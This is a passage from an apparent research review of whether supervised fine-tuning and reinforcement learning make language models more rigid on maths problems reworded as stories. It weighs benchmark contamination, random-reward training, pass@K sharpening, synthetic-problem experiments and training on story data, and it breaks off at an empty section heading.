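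- The last asks for the least value of a + b when b can be any number greater than 1. There is no least value, because b can always be a little closer to 1.

Six samples are too few to estimate the error rate for the whole set. But a model that reasons correctly loses marks when the reference answer is wrong, so such errors could make the stronger reasoners look more rigid than they are.

Two further experiments suggest that the rigidity depends partly on how the model is used. When Jang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens, its accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 30% to 51%, but its accuracy on the originals fell from 73% to 29%. A hint to follow the problem as written raised accuracy on the altered problems to 43% without reducing it on the originals, so the model could solve some of the problems it had been getting wrong. More reasoning helped o4-mini,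 however, whose accuracy on the altered MATH-500 problems rose from 26.5% at its lowest effort setting to 38.5% at its highest. Jang and colleagues say they have not identified which part of reinforcement learning might cause the rigidity.

### Changed methods and changed numbers

Cao and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on Math-Perturb, which comes from *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Twelve PhD students each took a share of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH and wrote Simple and Hard variants of them. Both kinds look almost the same as the originals but have new answers. The Hard variants also need a different and usually more difficult method.

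OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94.3% of the originals, 95.0% of the Simple variants and 78.5% of the Hard ones. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved 58.8%, 51.6% and 27.2%. Much of the loss on the Hard variants may come from their greater difficulty, so Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, choosing cases where the model had solved an easier version of the same problem. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors (eight) and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (five) to memorised methods or assumptions.

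One of these errors closely matches the prediction about familiar problems. The original problem asks for all integers n that satisfy an equation, and the Hard variant changes the equation and asks for the smallest such integer. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but listed all the solutions it found instead of giving only the smallest, which is 10. For 15 of the 18 models, repeating the original problem's answer accounted for less than 10% of the errors on the Hard variants.

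Huang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on a narrow range of problems would make models worse at the Hard variants. But when Cao and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary problems, scores rose even faster on the Hard variants than on the Simple ones. This was only a first stage of training, and they didn't test any model with later reinforcement learning on Math-Perturb. Huang and colleagues' results for 18 models give little evidence about the effect of later training, because none of the open models is paired with the model it was trained from. The closest pair is Gemini 2.0 Flash and the thinking version that Google built on it. The thinking version solved 78.1% of the Hard variants and the ordinary one 67.0%, which were 85% and 76% of their respective accuracies on the original problems. This counts against the idea that training in long reasoning always makes a model more rigid,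 but it doesn't show what any particular kind of training did.

VAR-MATH, by Yao and colleagues, changes only the numbers in existing problems. One original problem asks for the area of the region where ||x| − 1| + ||y| − 1| ≤ 1, which is 8. Replacing each 1 with 2 makes the area 32, so a model cannot succeed by remembering the old answer. One of the models tested, Light-R1-7B-DS, was made by further supervised fine-tuning of DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, although Yao and colleagues list it with models trained by reinforcement learning. It scored 78.6% on the original AMC problems and averaged 75.8% on the variants, a relative drop of 3.5%. Yao and colleagues did not test the distilled model, so the drop may have been larger or smaller before the further fine-tuning, but Light-R1 did not depend heavily on particular numbers after it.

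### How leaked problems can look like fragility

Contamination is an alternative explanation for lower accuracy on reworded problems. If test problems or close copies of them appear in a model's training data, the model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out. Rewording the problem makes the answer harder to recall, so accuracy falls even if the model understands story problems as well as before.

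Suppose a model can work out 12 of 30 problems in their original wording and 9 of the 30 when they are rewritten as stories, which is a relative drop of 25%. Further training then lets it recall the answers to 6 of the 18 original problems it couldn't work out, but only in their original wording. It now scores 18 on the originals and still 9 on the stories. The relative drop has doubled to 50%, although its ability to reason about either version is unchanged.

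In general, if $a$ and $b$ are the shares of originals and stories that the model can work out, and it recalls a share $\lambda$ of the originals it can't work out, the measured relative drop is

$$R = 1 - \frac{b}{a + \lambda(1-a)}.$$

Contamination can also occur alongside real progress. If the same model learns to work out 16 originals and 12 stories, and recalls the answers to 4 more originals, it scores 20 on the originals and 12 on the stories. Story accuracy has risen, but the relative drop has grown from 25% to 40%. AceMath-RL-Nemotron-7B shows a similar pattern on the AIME 2024 SG stories.

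Huang and colleagues made variants of problems from both MATH's training split, which developers are free to train on, and its test split, which they should not train on. Their data therefore provide a natural experiment on this effect, since the same model can be compared on problems it was more and less likely to have seen. The table shows accuracy on the originals and then on the Simple variants.

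| Model | Problems from the training split (%) | Problems from the test split (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3 → 7.3 | 5.2 → 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.1 → 35.4 | 24.4 → 26.1 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B-RL | 42.7 → 35.4 | 29.6 → 30.4 |
| NuminaMath-7B-CoT | 51.2 → 44.5 | 33.0 → 33.9 |
| o1-mini | 93.9 → 93.3 | 94.8 → 97.4 |

MetaMath-13B appears to lose more than three-quarters of its accuracy when problems from the training split are changed, but none when problems from the test split are changed. The next three models show the same pattern to a lesser degree. Both splits were changed in the same way, so the apparent fragility probably comes mostly from the models having seen the original problems. The stronger o1-mini loses almost no accuracy on either split.

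Contamination can explain why a drop grows after a later training stage only if that stage changes the contamination or its effect. The later training problems might include test problems, or the training might make it easier for the model to recall what it saw in pre-training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) defines a leak in SFT as training on a test question with a stronger model's solution, and a leak in reinforcement learning as rewarding the model's own attempts at a test question. It argues that reinforcement learning can conceal contamination. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) describes leaks in the reinforcement learning stage as largely overlooked, partly because pre-training and SFT directly make the training text more probable, while reinforcement learning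 works through rewards.

### Improvement from random rewards

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can draw out memorised answers comes from *Reasoning or Memorization?* by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They first checked whether the models had memorised the test problems by giving them the opening 60% of each problem and asking them to continue it. The table shows how often the models reproduced the rest exactly.

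| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, but to 2.0% of those in LiveMathBench, a newer collection. This is hard to explain unless many MATH-500 problems were in its pre-training data. However, a model can remember a problem's text without remembering its answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 6 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems word for word, but in ContextMATH it solved only about 3 of the 30 per attempt.

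Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with uninformative rewards. In one run, each attempt had a 50% chance of a reward, regardless of its answer. In another, the model received a reward for matching its own most common wrong answer. Both runs noticeably raised its accuracy on MATH-500. The same rewards had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy or lowered it, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct improved only slightly.

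Much of the improvement was in format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started with a chat template that lowered its score, and training largely restored the accuracy it had without the template. Wu and colleagues attribute the rest to GRPO's clipping rule. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6 before clipping affects it. Random rewards push the probability up and down about equally, and clipping limits both movements. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the lower limit is 0.68, but the upper limit is 1.02, above the maximum probability of 1. Clipping therefore limits only downward movements, and on balance the token becomes more probable. If the model already gives a memorised answer a high probability, even random rewards can make that answer more probable.

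To see what happens without memorised answers, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems with random numbers and operations. They trained on 700 problems and tested on 300, once with 5-step calculations and once with 10-step ones. The answers often have many decimal places, so the reward gave partial credit for being close:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|x-y|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|x-y|}{|y|+10^{-6}},\,1\right),$$

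where $x$ is the model's answer and $y$ is the correct one. If the correct answer is 50, an answer of 50.5 earns about 0.75.

With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and ended above the best of its 16 attempts before this training. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain. Performance collapsed with inverted rewards, which gave lower rewards for better answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also needed correct rewards to improve, but it never exceeded the best of its 16 initial attempts.

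Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main reason random rewards work on MATH-500. The comparison supports this, but the two tests differ in more than contamination. Long arithmetic has little in common with competition mathematics, and only one of the two rewards gave partial credit. An earlier paper on random rewards instead proposed that they bring out useful habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code, which would help less with plain arithmetic. Testing random rewards on new competition problems would be a closer comparison.

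The finding means that a gain on MATH-500 or AIME 2024 may come partly from retrieving answers, especially when the starting model is Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Reinforcement learning on Qwen models can still do more than retrieve answers, since the model learned something new from correct rewards on clean data.

### What the two AIME exams suggest

An exam held after a model's training can help to separate the two explanations. If later training over-specialises a model, accuracy on the original problems should pull ahead of accuracy on the stories even on a new exam. If leaked problems are the cause, the gap should stop growing there. AIME 2025 took place in February 2025, after Alibaba had released Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek had released its first distilled models, so neither could have trained on it. (The developers of some later models could have, and so could Alibaba with Qwen3.)

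Of the 28 open models in Cao and colleagues' main table, 21 lost a larger share of their accuracy on the SG stories for AIME 2025 than on those for AIME 2024. This is evidence against contamination, because leaks that inflated scores on the original 2024 problems should have made the 2024 loss larger. But the 2025 stories may be harder to interpret, so it is better to compare how much training changed each score.

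The table does this for two groups of models, giving average gains in percentage points. The first group is four models trained by reinforcement learning directly from Qwen2.5-Math-7B: Oat-Zero-7B, Eurus-2-7B-PRIME-Zero, SRL-Zero-7B and DeepMath-Zero-Math-7B. The second group is the six models that had reinforcement learning on mathematics after an earlier stage of tuning.

| Group | AIME 2024, original | AIME 2024, SG | AIME 2025, original | AIME 2025, SG |
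|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL from the base model | +14 | +8 | +6 | +6 |
| Later RL | +11 | +4 | +8 | +3 |

The first group looks like a case of contamination. Its gain on the original problems was less than half as large on AIME 2025 as on AIME 2024, while its gain on the stories hardly changed. The gain on the original problems was 6 points larger than the gain on the stories for AIME 2024, but no larger for AIME 2025. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised parts of AIME 2024 but not AIME 2025, and Hochlehnert and colleagues' finding that Oat-Zero's gain nearly vanished on AIME 2025. But 6 points is only about two problems, and all four models share a parent model and were tested on the same stories.

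The second group, which matters more for the claim about later training, does not show this pattern. Its scores rose more on the original problems than on the stories, by 7 points on AIME 2024 and 5 points on AIME 2025, so contamination of the older exam can't explain most of the difference. Contamination also fits poorly with the results on MATH-500, where the relative drop shrank in all six models even though this was the set that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised best.

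This does not establish over-specialisation by elimination. The total relative drop for the second group grew from 32% to 40% on the AIME 2024 SG stories, but only from 53% to 55% on the AIME 2025 ones. The first increase again depends heavily on the story score of DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model. If that model had solved one story fewer, the drop would have grown from 37% to 40%. Increases as small as 2 or 3 points could come from chance, or from newly solved problems whose stories are harder to read.

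AIME 2026 would make a better test because it took place after the release of every model in ContextMATH. Researchers could turn its problems into stories and test a model on both versions before and after reinforcement learning, using a pair such as R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and AceMath-RL-Nemotron-7B. They could then compare the two only on problems that both solve in the original wording. If the later model solved fewer of these problems as stories, neither leaked answers nor harder problems would explain the loss, and over-specialisation would become much more plausible. Researchers could also give the MATH-500 stories to a model trained with random rewards. If its accuracy rose on the original problems but not on the stories, that would show directly that retrieved answers can make a model look less robust.

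## Prior exposure and the limits of what reinforcement learning can reach

Reinforcement learning can reward a solution only after the model has produced it, so under GRPO a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. This suggests another reason why later training might do little for problems written as stories, besides a lack of practice in formulation and over-specialisation. RL may mostly strengthen what a model can already do some of the time, and so help in a new context only if the model learned to use the skill there in earlier training. On this view, later training often has too few successes to build on, but it doesn't make the model worse at reading stories.

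### Sharpening and expansion

Researchers speak of "sharpening" when training only makes a model's existing solutions more frequent, so that pass@1 rises but pass@K for large $K$ does not. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $K$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of six problems on any attempt, and no chance of solving another four. Its pass@1 is 3%, but its pass@128 is about 60%, because 128 attempts almost guarantee a success on each of the six. If RL raises the 5% to 60%, pass@1 rises to 36% and pass@128 stays at about 60%. If training also gives the model a 2% chance on one of the other four problems, pass@1 hardly changes, at 36.2%, but pass@128 rises to about 69%.

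Sharpening could also increase a relative drop in accuracy. A model may sometimes solve a type of problem in standard notation but never as a story. RL can then raise its accuracy in standard notation while its accuracy on the story version stays at zero.

### The evidence for sharpening

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one experiment, they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256.

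| GRPO steps | Training problems (%) | New problems (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

On the new problems, the first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3 more points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4 points. With longer training, the model therefore solved some problems more reliably but lost the ability to solve others, even in 256 attempts.

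Yue and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version that another group had trained by RL. The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and the RL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. But they sampled each problem 1,024 times, which gives random guessing a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once. So they removed the problems that the model could occasionally answer without reasoning, and found a similar pattern in the remaining 18. They also read the solutions to the hardest of these. The base model had a sound solution to five of the six they could judge, and the RL model to four of six. In programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests, the starting models also overtook the RL models as the number of attempts grew.

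By contrast, the distilled model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a clearly higher pass@K than its base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for every number of attempts, while Oat-Zero-7B, trained by RL from the same base, did not. Cao and colleagues' main example uses the same distilled model and base, so the distillation stage in that example probably gave the model new solutions to draw on. Most of the RL models that Yue and colleagues tested started from a base or instruction-tuned model. They tested one that had RL after distillation, the programming model DeepCoder-14B, and it showed the same pattern as the other RL models.

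*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports sharpening on easier problems. RL corrected Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's answers to 29 grade-school problems, but the base model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. However, another 2,000 training steps brought a modest gain in reasoning, so a short run may not show everything RL can do.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) states flatly that RL does not expand a model's abilities, but on much thinner evidence. After RL, Qwen3-14B's pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The pass@64 figures are consistent with a 30-problem exam on which the model solved 20 problems before RL and 19 after, a difference that chance could easily produce.

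### Replies that found real gains

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that pass@K is a flawed measure because it gives base models credit for correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. The paper's alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the chain of thought (the written reasoning steps) and the answer are correct. By this measure, DAPO-Qwen-32B did better than its base model for every number of attempts up to 1,024.

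They also prove that rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer, and $\beta$ the chance that faulty reasoning does. If $\alpha > \beta$, GRPO gives sound attempts a positive advantage on average and faulty ones a negative advantage. For example, if a fifth of the attempts are sound, with $\alpha$ = 0.9 and $\beta$ = 0.1, then 26% of all attempts earn the reward, and the average advantage is about +1.46 for a sound attempt and −0.36 for a faulty one. But the proof assumes that some attempts are already sound, so it gives no reason to expect progress on a type of story that the model always misreads.

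Wen and colleagues had too many solutions to check by hand, so they used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B as the judge and confirmed its reliability on a sample. Their result depends on how well an 8B model can find mistakes in a 32B model's work. It also conflicts with an earlier finding by Yue and colleagues, who read solutions themselves and found that the base model reasoned soundly about as often as the RL model, though they used a smaller model and read solutions to only a handful of problems.

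Other replies concern tasks that pre-training is less likely to have covered. *KARL* (2026) describes using RL to train GLM 4.5 Air, a much larger model, as a knowledge agent, which involves more than answering a question in one step. After three rounds of training, its best of two attempts scored higher than the starting model's best of 16. That is hard to explain by sharpening alone, although 16 attempts are far fewer than the 256 or 1,024 that let base models catch up in mathematics. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that gains from RL on programming tasks carried over to harder variants that the model had rarely solved before, but that success stayed near zero on tasks that needed a qualitatively different solution.

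### Zoo problems and school problems

Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what data the Qwen models were pre-trained on, so these comparisons can't establish which skills the models had before RL. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch on synthetic problems. (This is Xiang Yue, not the Yang Yue who led the pass@K study.) The models have only 100 million parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens.

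Each problem begins as a dependency graph, a set of quantities in which some are calculated from others by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. A template then turns the graph into a word problem about animals in a zoo, schools in a city or a film festival. In one school problem, the solver first adds up the schools in Westhaven City (3 + 3 + 2 = 8). Brightford has the same number of medical schools, and Evervale City has twice as many (16). Finally, the solver works out 2x + 18 = 22 to find that Evervale City has two high schools. The same graph could describe lions and elephants with identical arithmetic. The difficulty of a problem is measured by its number of operations.

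An attempt counts as correct only if a program confirms that every intermediate step and the final answer are right, so lucky guesses can't inflate pass@K.

To test transfer to a new setting, Zhang and colleagues pre-trained models mostly on zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations and varied the share of school problems. They then applied GRPO to about 200,000 problems. The table combines results from their main experiment and two experiments in the appendix. "Simplest" means problems with two operations, and "all levels" means 2 to 20.

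| School problems in pre-training | School problems in RL | Effect of RL on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| None, or 0.1% (simplest) | 50% | No transfer |
| 1% or 10% (simplest) | 50% | Large gains, up to 60 points in pass@128 |
| 1% (simplest) | 0% or 1% | Very little transfer |
| 1% (simplest) | 10% | Gain of more than 76 points in pass@128 |
| 0.1% (all levels) | 0% | Substantial transfer |

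The models in the first row failed even though half of the RL problems, around 100,000, were about schools. Their reward did not rise during training. With ten times as much exposure in pre-training, the models learned during RL to combine simple steps to solve school problems with up to 20 operations, although the only school problems they had seen before RL had two.

The appendix shows that exposure in pre-training is not always enough. When pre-training covered only the simplest school problems, RL on zoo problems alone kept performance on zoo problems high but improved performance on school problems little. Improving on school problems required including them in RL too. A 10% share produced most of the gain, and raising it to 50% or 100% added little.

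The last row is an exception to the 1% threshold. A share of 0.1% was too small when it contained only the simplest problems, but it worked when it covered all levels of difficulty, even without school problems in the RL stage. The content of the early examples seems to matter as much as their number.

When Zhang and colleagues used only school problems in the RL stage, the model stayed just as good at zoo problems. RL in one setting therefore doesn't necessarily over-specialise a model and damage its skill in another, at least with models this small and problems this regular.

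### Problems at the edge of a model's ability

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test for difficulty. They pre-trained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations in all three settings, until it could solve nearly all of them within 128 attempts. It could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost never those with 15 to 20.

RL improved pass@1 on the familiar problems but not pass@128, regardless of which problems were used for training. This is the sharpening that Yue and colleagues found. On harder problems, the result depended on the RL data. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points and also helped with the hardest problems. When the training problems were too easy or too hard, the reward levelled off early, probably because nearly all attempts at a problem had the same result.

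This reconciles much of the conflicting evidence. Standard mathematics tests cover material that appears many times in base models' training data, and RL can do little there except make the models more reliable. The clearest expansions of ability come from tasks that a base model can only just do. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, calls the debate unresolved but describes a similar pattern, in which the effect of RL depends on how close a task is to the limit of the base model's ability.

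A developer can also move that limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes having a teacher give a model slight help on a few problems where all its attempts had failed. Once some attempts succeeded, RL had something to reinforce, and pass@256 rose more consistently than with ordinary RL.

RL adds less when earlier training has been thorough. Zhang and colleagues varied how much of the data consisted of problems near the top of the pre-training range. The gain from RL on the hardest problems was largest, at more than 22 points in pass@128, when that share was 20%, and it shrank as the share grew. Similarly, DeepMath-Omn-1.5B gained little from RL after a very successful supervised stage.

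### Supervised training before reinforcement learning

Developers sometimes add a stage called mid-training between pre-training and RL. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the model continues to learn from worked solutions token by token, but on a narrower set of problems close to those used for RL. This stage is the part of their study most like a first stage of SFT.

To compare the stages fairly, they converted the computation used for RL into an equivalent number of supervised tokens:

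$$T_{\text{RL}} \approx \tfrac{5}{3}\,N\,r\,L,$$

where $N$ is the number of problems, $r$ the number of attempts at each and $L$ the maximum length in tokens. With six attempts of 2,048 tokens, 100 steps of 1,024 problems cost as much as about 2.1 billion tokens of mid-training.

They then divided a fixed budget between the two stages and trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations. A split of 80% mid-training and 20% RL gave the best pass@1 on new problems of that difficulty. The reverse split was best on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where it beat RL alone by 10.8%. Both results held when they changed the size of the budget. More supervised training therefore helped with problems like those in the training data, while more RL helped with harder ones, provided that some supervised training came first.

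Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, examined more closely what the supervised stage provides. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and arithmetic problems in which invented symbols replace the numbers 0 to 10. Some problems ask for the result of a series of steps, and others give the result and ask for the starting value. The model can work forwards through the steps, which suits the first type, or backwards from the result, which suits the second. The SFT solutions, all for problems with 2 to 5 steps, worked forwards, backwards or in a random mixture of the two. The table shows pass@1 on longer problems, with 6 to 9 steps.

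| Solutions in SFT | After SFT (%) | After RL on 2–5 steps (%) | After RL on 6–9 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0 | 48.0 | 58.3 |
| Backwards only | 24.5 | 18.4 | 50.8 |
| Both | 47.0 | 60.0 | 95.7 |

After SFT on both methods, the model chose between them at random. RL quickly taught it to match the method to the problem, and accuracy on harder problems rose to almost 96%. The models that had learned only one method never discovered the other. RL could make the model that had learned the backwards method nearly perfect on problems that suited that method, but its accuracy on the rest stayed at about 12%.

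Combining skills is especially relevant to story problems, since a model must both formulate and solve them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that combining existing skills is itself a new skill, which RL can teach. Krishnamurthy and colleagues, however, found that RL improved performance on chains of three to five linked problems if SFT had included chains of two, but not if SFT had included no chains, even though the model could solve the separate parts.

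*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar result for chains of four operations on strings of text. RL alone stayed below 3% accuracy. A supervised warm-up on combined operations reached about 40%, and RL then raised this to about 50%. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that training on isolated mathematical skills did not reliably carry over to problems that combine them, and *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports the same for tasks on data structures. If this also holds for formulating and solving, RL that trains only the solving may improve story accuracy less than hoped.

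A supervised stage can also use up gains that RL would otherwise have made. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares RL with and without prior SFT, starting from the same partly pretrained model. After SFT, RL only sharpened the model. Without SFT, RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper suggests this is because SFT had already shown the model correct solutions to the same questions, so the model had little left to discover during RL.

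### From tiny models to ContextMATH

These experiments give a plausible reason why an earlier training stage can matter more than reinforcement learning (RL). The earlier stage determines which methods the model sometimes uses successfully, and RL can strengthen only those. The results for the smallest models in ContextMATH fit this explanation well. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model solved very few CS stories, and later RL on mathematics barely helped with them, though it helped somewhat with the easier SG stories.

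But Cao and colleagues' SFT runs on ordinary problems contained no stories, so exposure to stories can't explain why the first stage was so effective. The models must have learned to read stories mainly in pre-training. SFT more likely added reasoning methods that work in any setting, such as setting out the conditions and trying another approach when one fails. The explanation therefore fits reasoning methods better than problem settings.

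The strictest version of the explanation doesn't fit either. Later RL on mathematics usually raised story accuracy in ContextMATH, apparently with few or no stories in the training problems. That looks more like the result for Zhang and colleagues' models whose earlier training included school problems at all levels than for those whose training included only the simplest. This is to be expected of models pre-trained on a large part of the internet, where word problems are common. Whether transfer is full or partial may therefore depend on the type of story. A plain retelling resembles many textbook problems, while stories that convey a power of 3 only indirectly, through two failed drone flights, are presumably rare.

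The percentages should not carry over to large models. One per cent of Zhang and colleagues' pre-training data is about 100 million tokens, all on one kind of school problem. A model without that exposure had probably never been trained on the word "school", whereas a Qwen model's training data includes many other texts about drones and energy systems. The synthetic problems also state most relations outright, in sentences such as "the number of elementary schools in Brightford equals 3", so they require much less interpretation than those in ContextMATH. The more general finding, that RL needs some initial success, is safer to apply to large models, because it follows from how GRPO calculates its updates and is consistent with the 1.5B experiments that used invented symbols.

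Cao and colleagues could run a first check on real models without any new training. Each open model in ContextMATH attempted every story 16 times, so they could count the stories that AceMath-RL-Nemotron-7B solved and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B never did. A large number would suggest that RL had extended what the model could do, although the distilled model might have solved those stories with more than 16 attempts. If nearly all of the gain came from stories that the distilled model already solved occasionally, that would point to sharpening.

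## Training on contextual problems directly

Later training stages may do little to improve performance on story problems because of the training method, or because nearly all the training problems were in standard notation. An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the method fixed and changing the problems. Cao and colleagues did this for a first stage of SFT, but not for a later stage or for reinforcement learning. Other groups have used reinforcement learning to reward models for extracting the mathematics from a text, though mostly on other kinds of problems.

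### Fifty thousand stories

To create training stories, Cao and colleagues rewrote problems from DeepMath-103K using the same procedure that produced the benchmark. There were too many stories for experts to review, so the researchers had Qwen3-32B attempt each one and kept the 50,000 for which its final answer matched the original problem's. The runs on ordinary problems used the original versions of those 50,000 problems, and a third set of runs used both versions, or 100,000 examples in total.

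Matching answers is a sensible filter because a faulty retelling often changes the answer. The drone story would fail the check if the solver took "below" literally. But the filter also removes sound stories that Qwen3-32B misread, which may be the most useful ones for training a model to read problems correctly. It can also miss a fault that doesn't change the answer.

Each cell of the table lists three accuracies, after training on ordinary problems, on stories and on the mixture, in that order.

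| Model and test | Original (%) | SG (%) | CS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, AIME 2024 | 32.5 / 34.2 / 36.9 | 27.3 / 32.1 / 31.7 | 14.2 / 17.3 / 19.2 |
| 8B, AIME 2024 | 44.4 / 47.7 / 46.2 | 35.4 / 44.8 / 42.4 | 20.0 / 30.6 / 29.5 |
| 14B, AIME 2024 | 50.4 / 58.3 / 56.5 | 39.0 / 46.4 / 52.5 | 25.2 / 38.8 / 38.8 |
| 4B, AIME 2025 | 27.9 / 31.7 / 30.2 | 18.5 / 20.2 / 22.1 | 11.5 / 11.9 / 12.7 |
| 8B, AIME 2025 | 32.7 / 37.5 / 35.9 | 21.2 / 25.8 / 26.8 | 15.0 / 20.6 / 20.5 |
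| 14B, AIME 2025 | 41.7 / 50.0 / 47.2 | 25.2 / 30.3 / 34.6 | 20.4 / 23.9 / 26.5 |
| 4B, MATH-500 | 80.5 / 78.8 / 81.4 | 65.5 / 70.8 / 72.3 | – |
| 8B, MATH-500 | 85.7 / 84.4 / 85.9 | 74.0 / 76.4 / 76.7 | – |
| 14B, MATH-500 | 85.9 / 85.5 / 86.7 | 73.4 / 77.5 / 77.8 | – |

In every comparison, models trained on stories or on the mixture had higher story accuracy than models trained on ordinary problems. Training on the mixture raised average accuracy across the four sets of AIME stories by about 4 points for the 4B model, 7 for the 8B model and 11 for the 14B model.

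Training on the mixture also gave a smaller relative drop than training on ordinary problems in all 15 comparisons, and a smaller absolute drop in 13 of them. For the 14B model on the AIME 2024 SG stories, the relative drop was 23% after training on ordinary problems, 20% after training on stories alone and 7% after training on the mixture. Training on stories alone gave a smaller relative drop than training on ordinary problems in 12 of the 15 comparisons.

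Alibaba's released Qwen3-14B has a larger relative drop on the AIME 2024 SG stories (19%), but it solves 64.6% of them, compared with 52.5% for the 14B model trained on the mixture. Every model in these runs solved fewer than 40% of the CS stories from each exam.

Two other tests contained no retold problems. On AMC23, models trained on the mixture scored 0.7 to 2.7 points higher than models trained on ordinary problems, and those trained on stories alone scored slightly lower. On Math-Perturb, the mixture's advantage was 0 to 3 points. Cao and colleagues conclude that training on stories improves robustness to changed problems, but the effect is small. The 14B model's accuracy on the Hard variants was 88% of its accuracy on the Simple ones after training on ordinary problems, and 86% after training on the mixture. Training on stories therefore helped mainly with stories and did little harm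 to performance on other problems.

### Other differences between the runs

Training on stories also raised accuracy on the original AIME problems, by about 8 points for the 14B model on each exam, although the training set contained no problems in that form. This gain more likely comes from a change of teacher than from practice in reading stories. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions to the ordinary problems, while the solutions to the stories appear to come from Qwen3-32B, which had solved them for the filter. Solutions by a model of the same family may suit Qwen3 students better.

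A better teacher would raise accuracy on stories too. When the 14B model was trained on stories instead of ordinary problems, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 SG stories rose almost in proportion to its accuracy on the originals, so better solving could account for nearly all of the gain. The MATH-500 results are clearer evidence that the stories themselves helped, because all three models became 2 to 5 points more accurate on the stories but slightly less accurate on the originals. Cao and colleagues could settle this by having Qwen3-32B solve the ordinary problems as well and repeating the training runs that used them.

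The mixture also had the advantage of more distinct examples. Every run had the same number of steps, so a model trained on 50,000 examples saw each one about three times, while a model trained on the mixture saw 100,000 examples about one and a half times each. The mixture gave each problem a second wording and a second solution, without adding new mathematics. Hou and colleagues found that more solutions per problem can improve SFT even when the wording stays the same. DeepMath-103K includes three R1 solutions to each problem, so a fairer comparison would use a model trained on two solutions to each ordinary problem.

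The same procedure produced both the training stories and the test stories. The models may have learned patterns specific to that procedure, such as where it tends to embed a condition, as well as a more general reading skill. Testing them on stories written by people would show how much of what they learned carries over.

All these runs began from base models, so they test only the first stage of training. They show that changing the training problems alone, with the same method, can improve robustness, so standard notation plausibly limited robustness gains in the later stages too.

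### Later fine-tuning on reworded material

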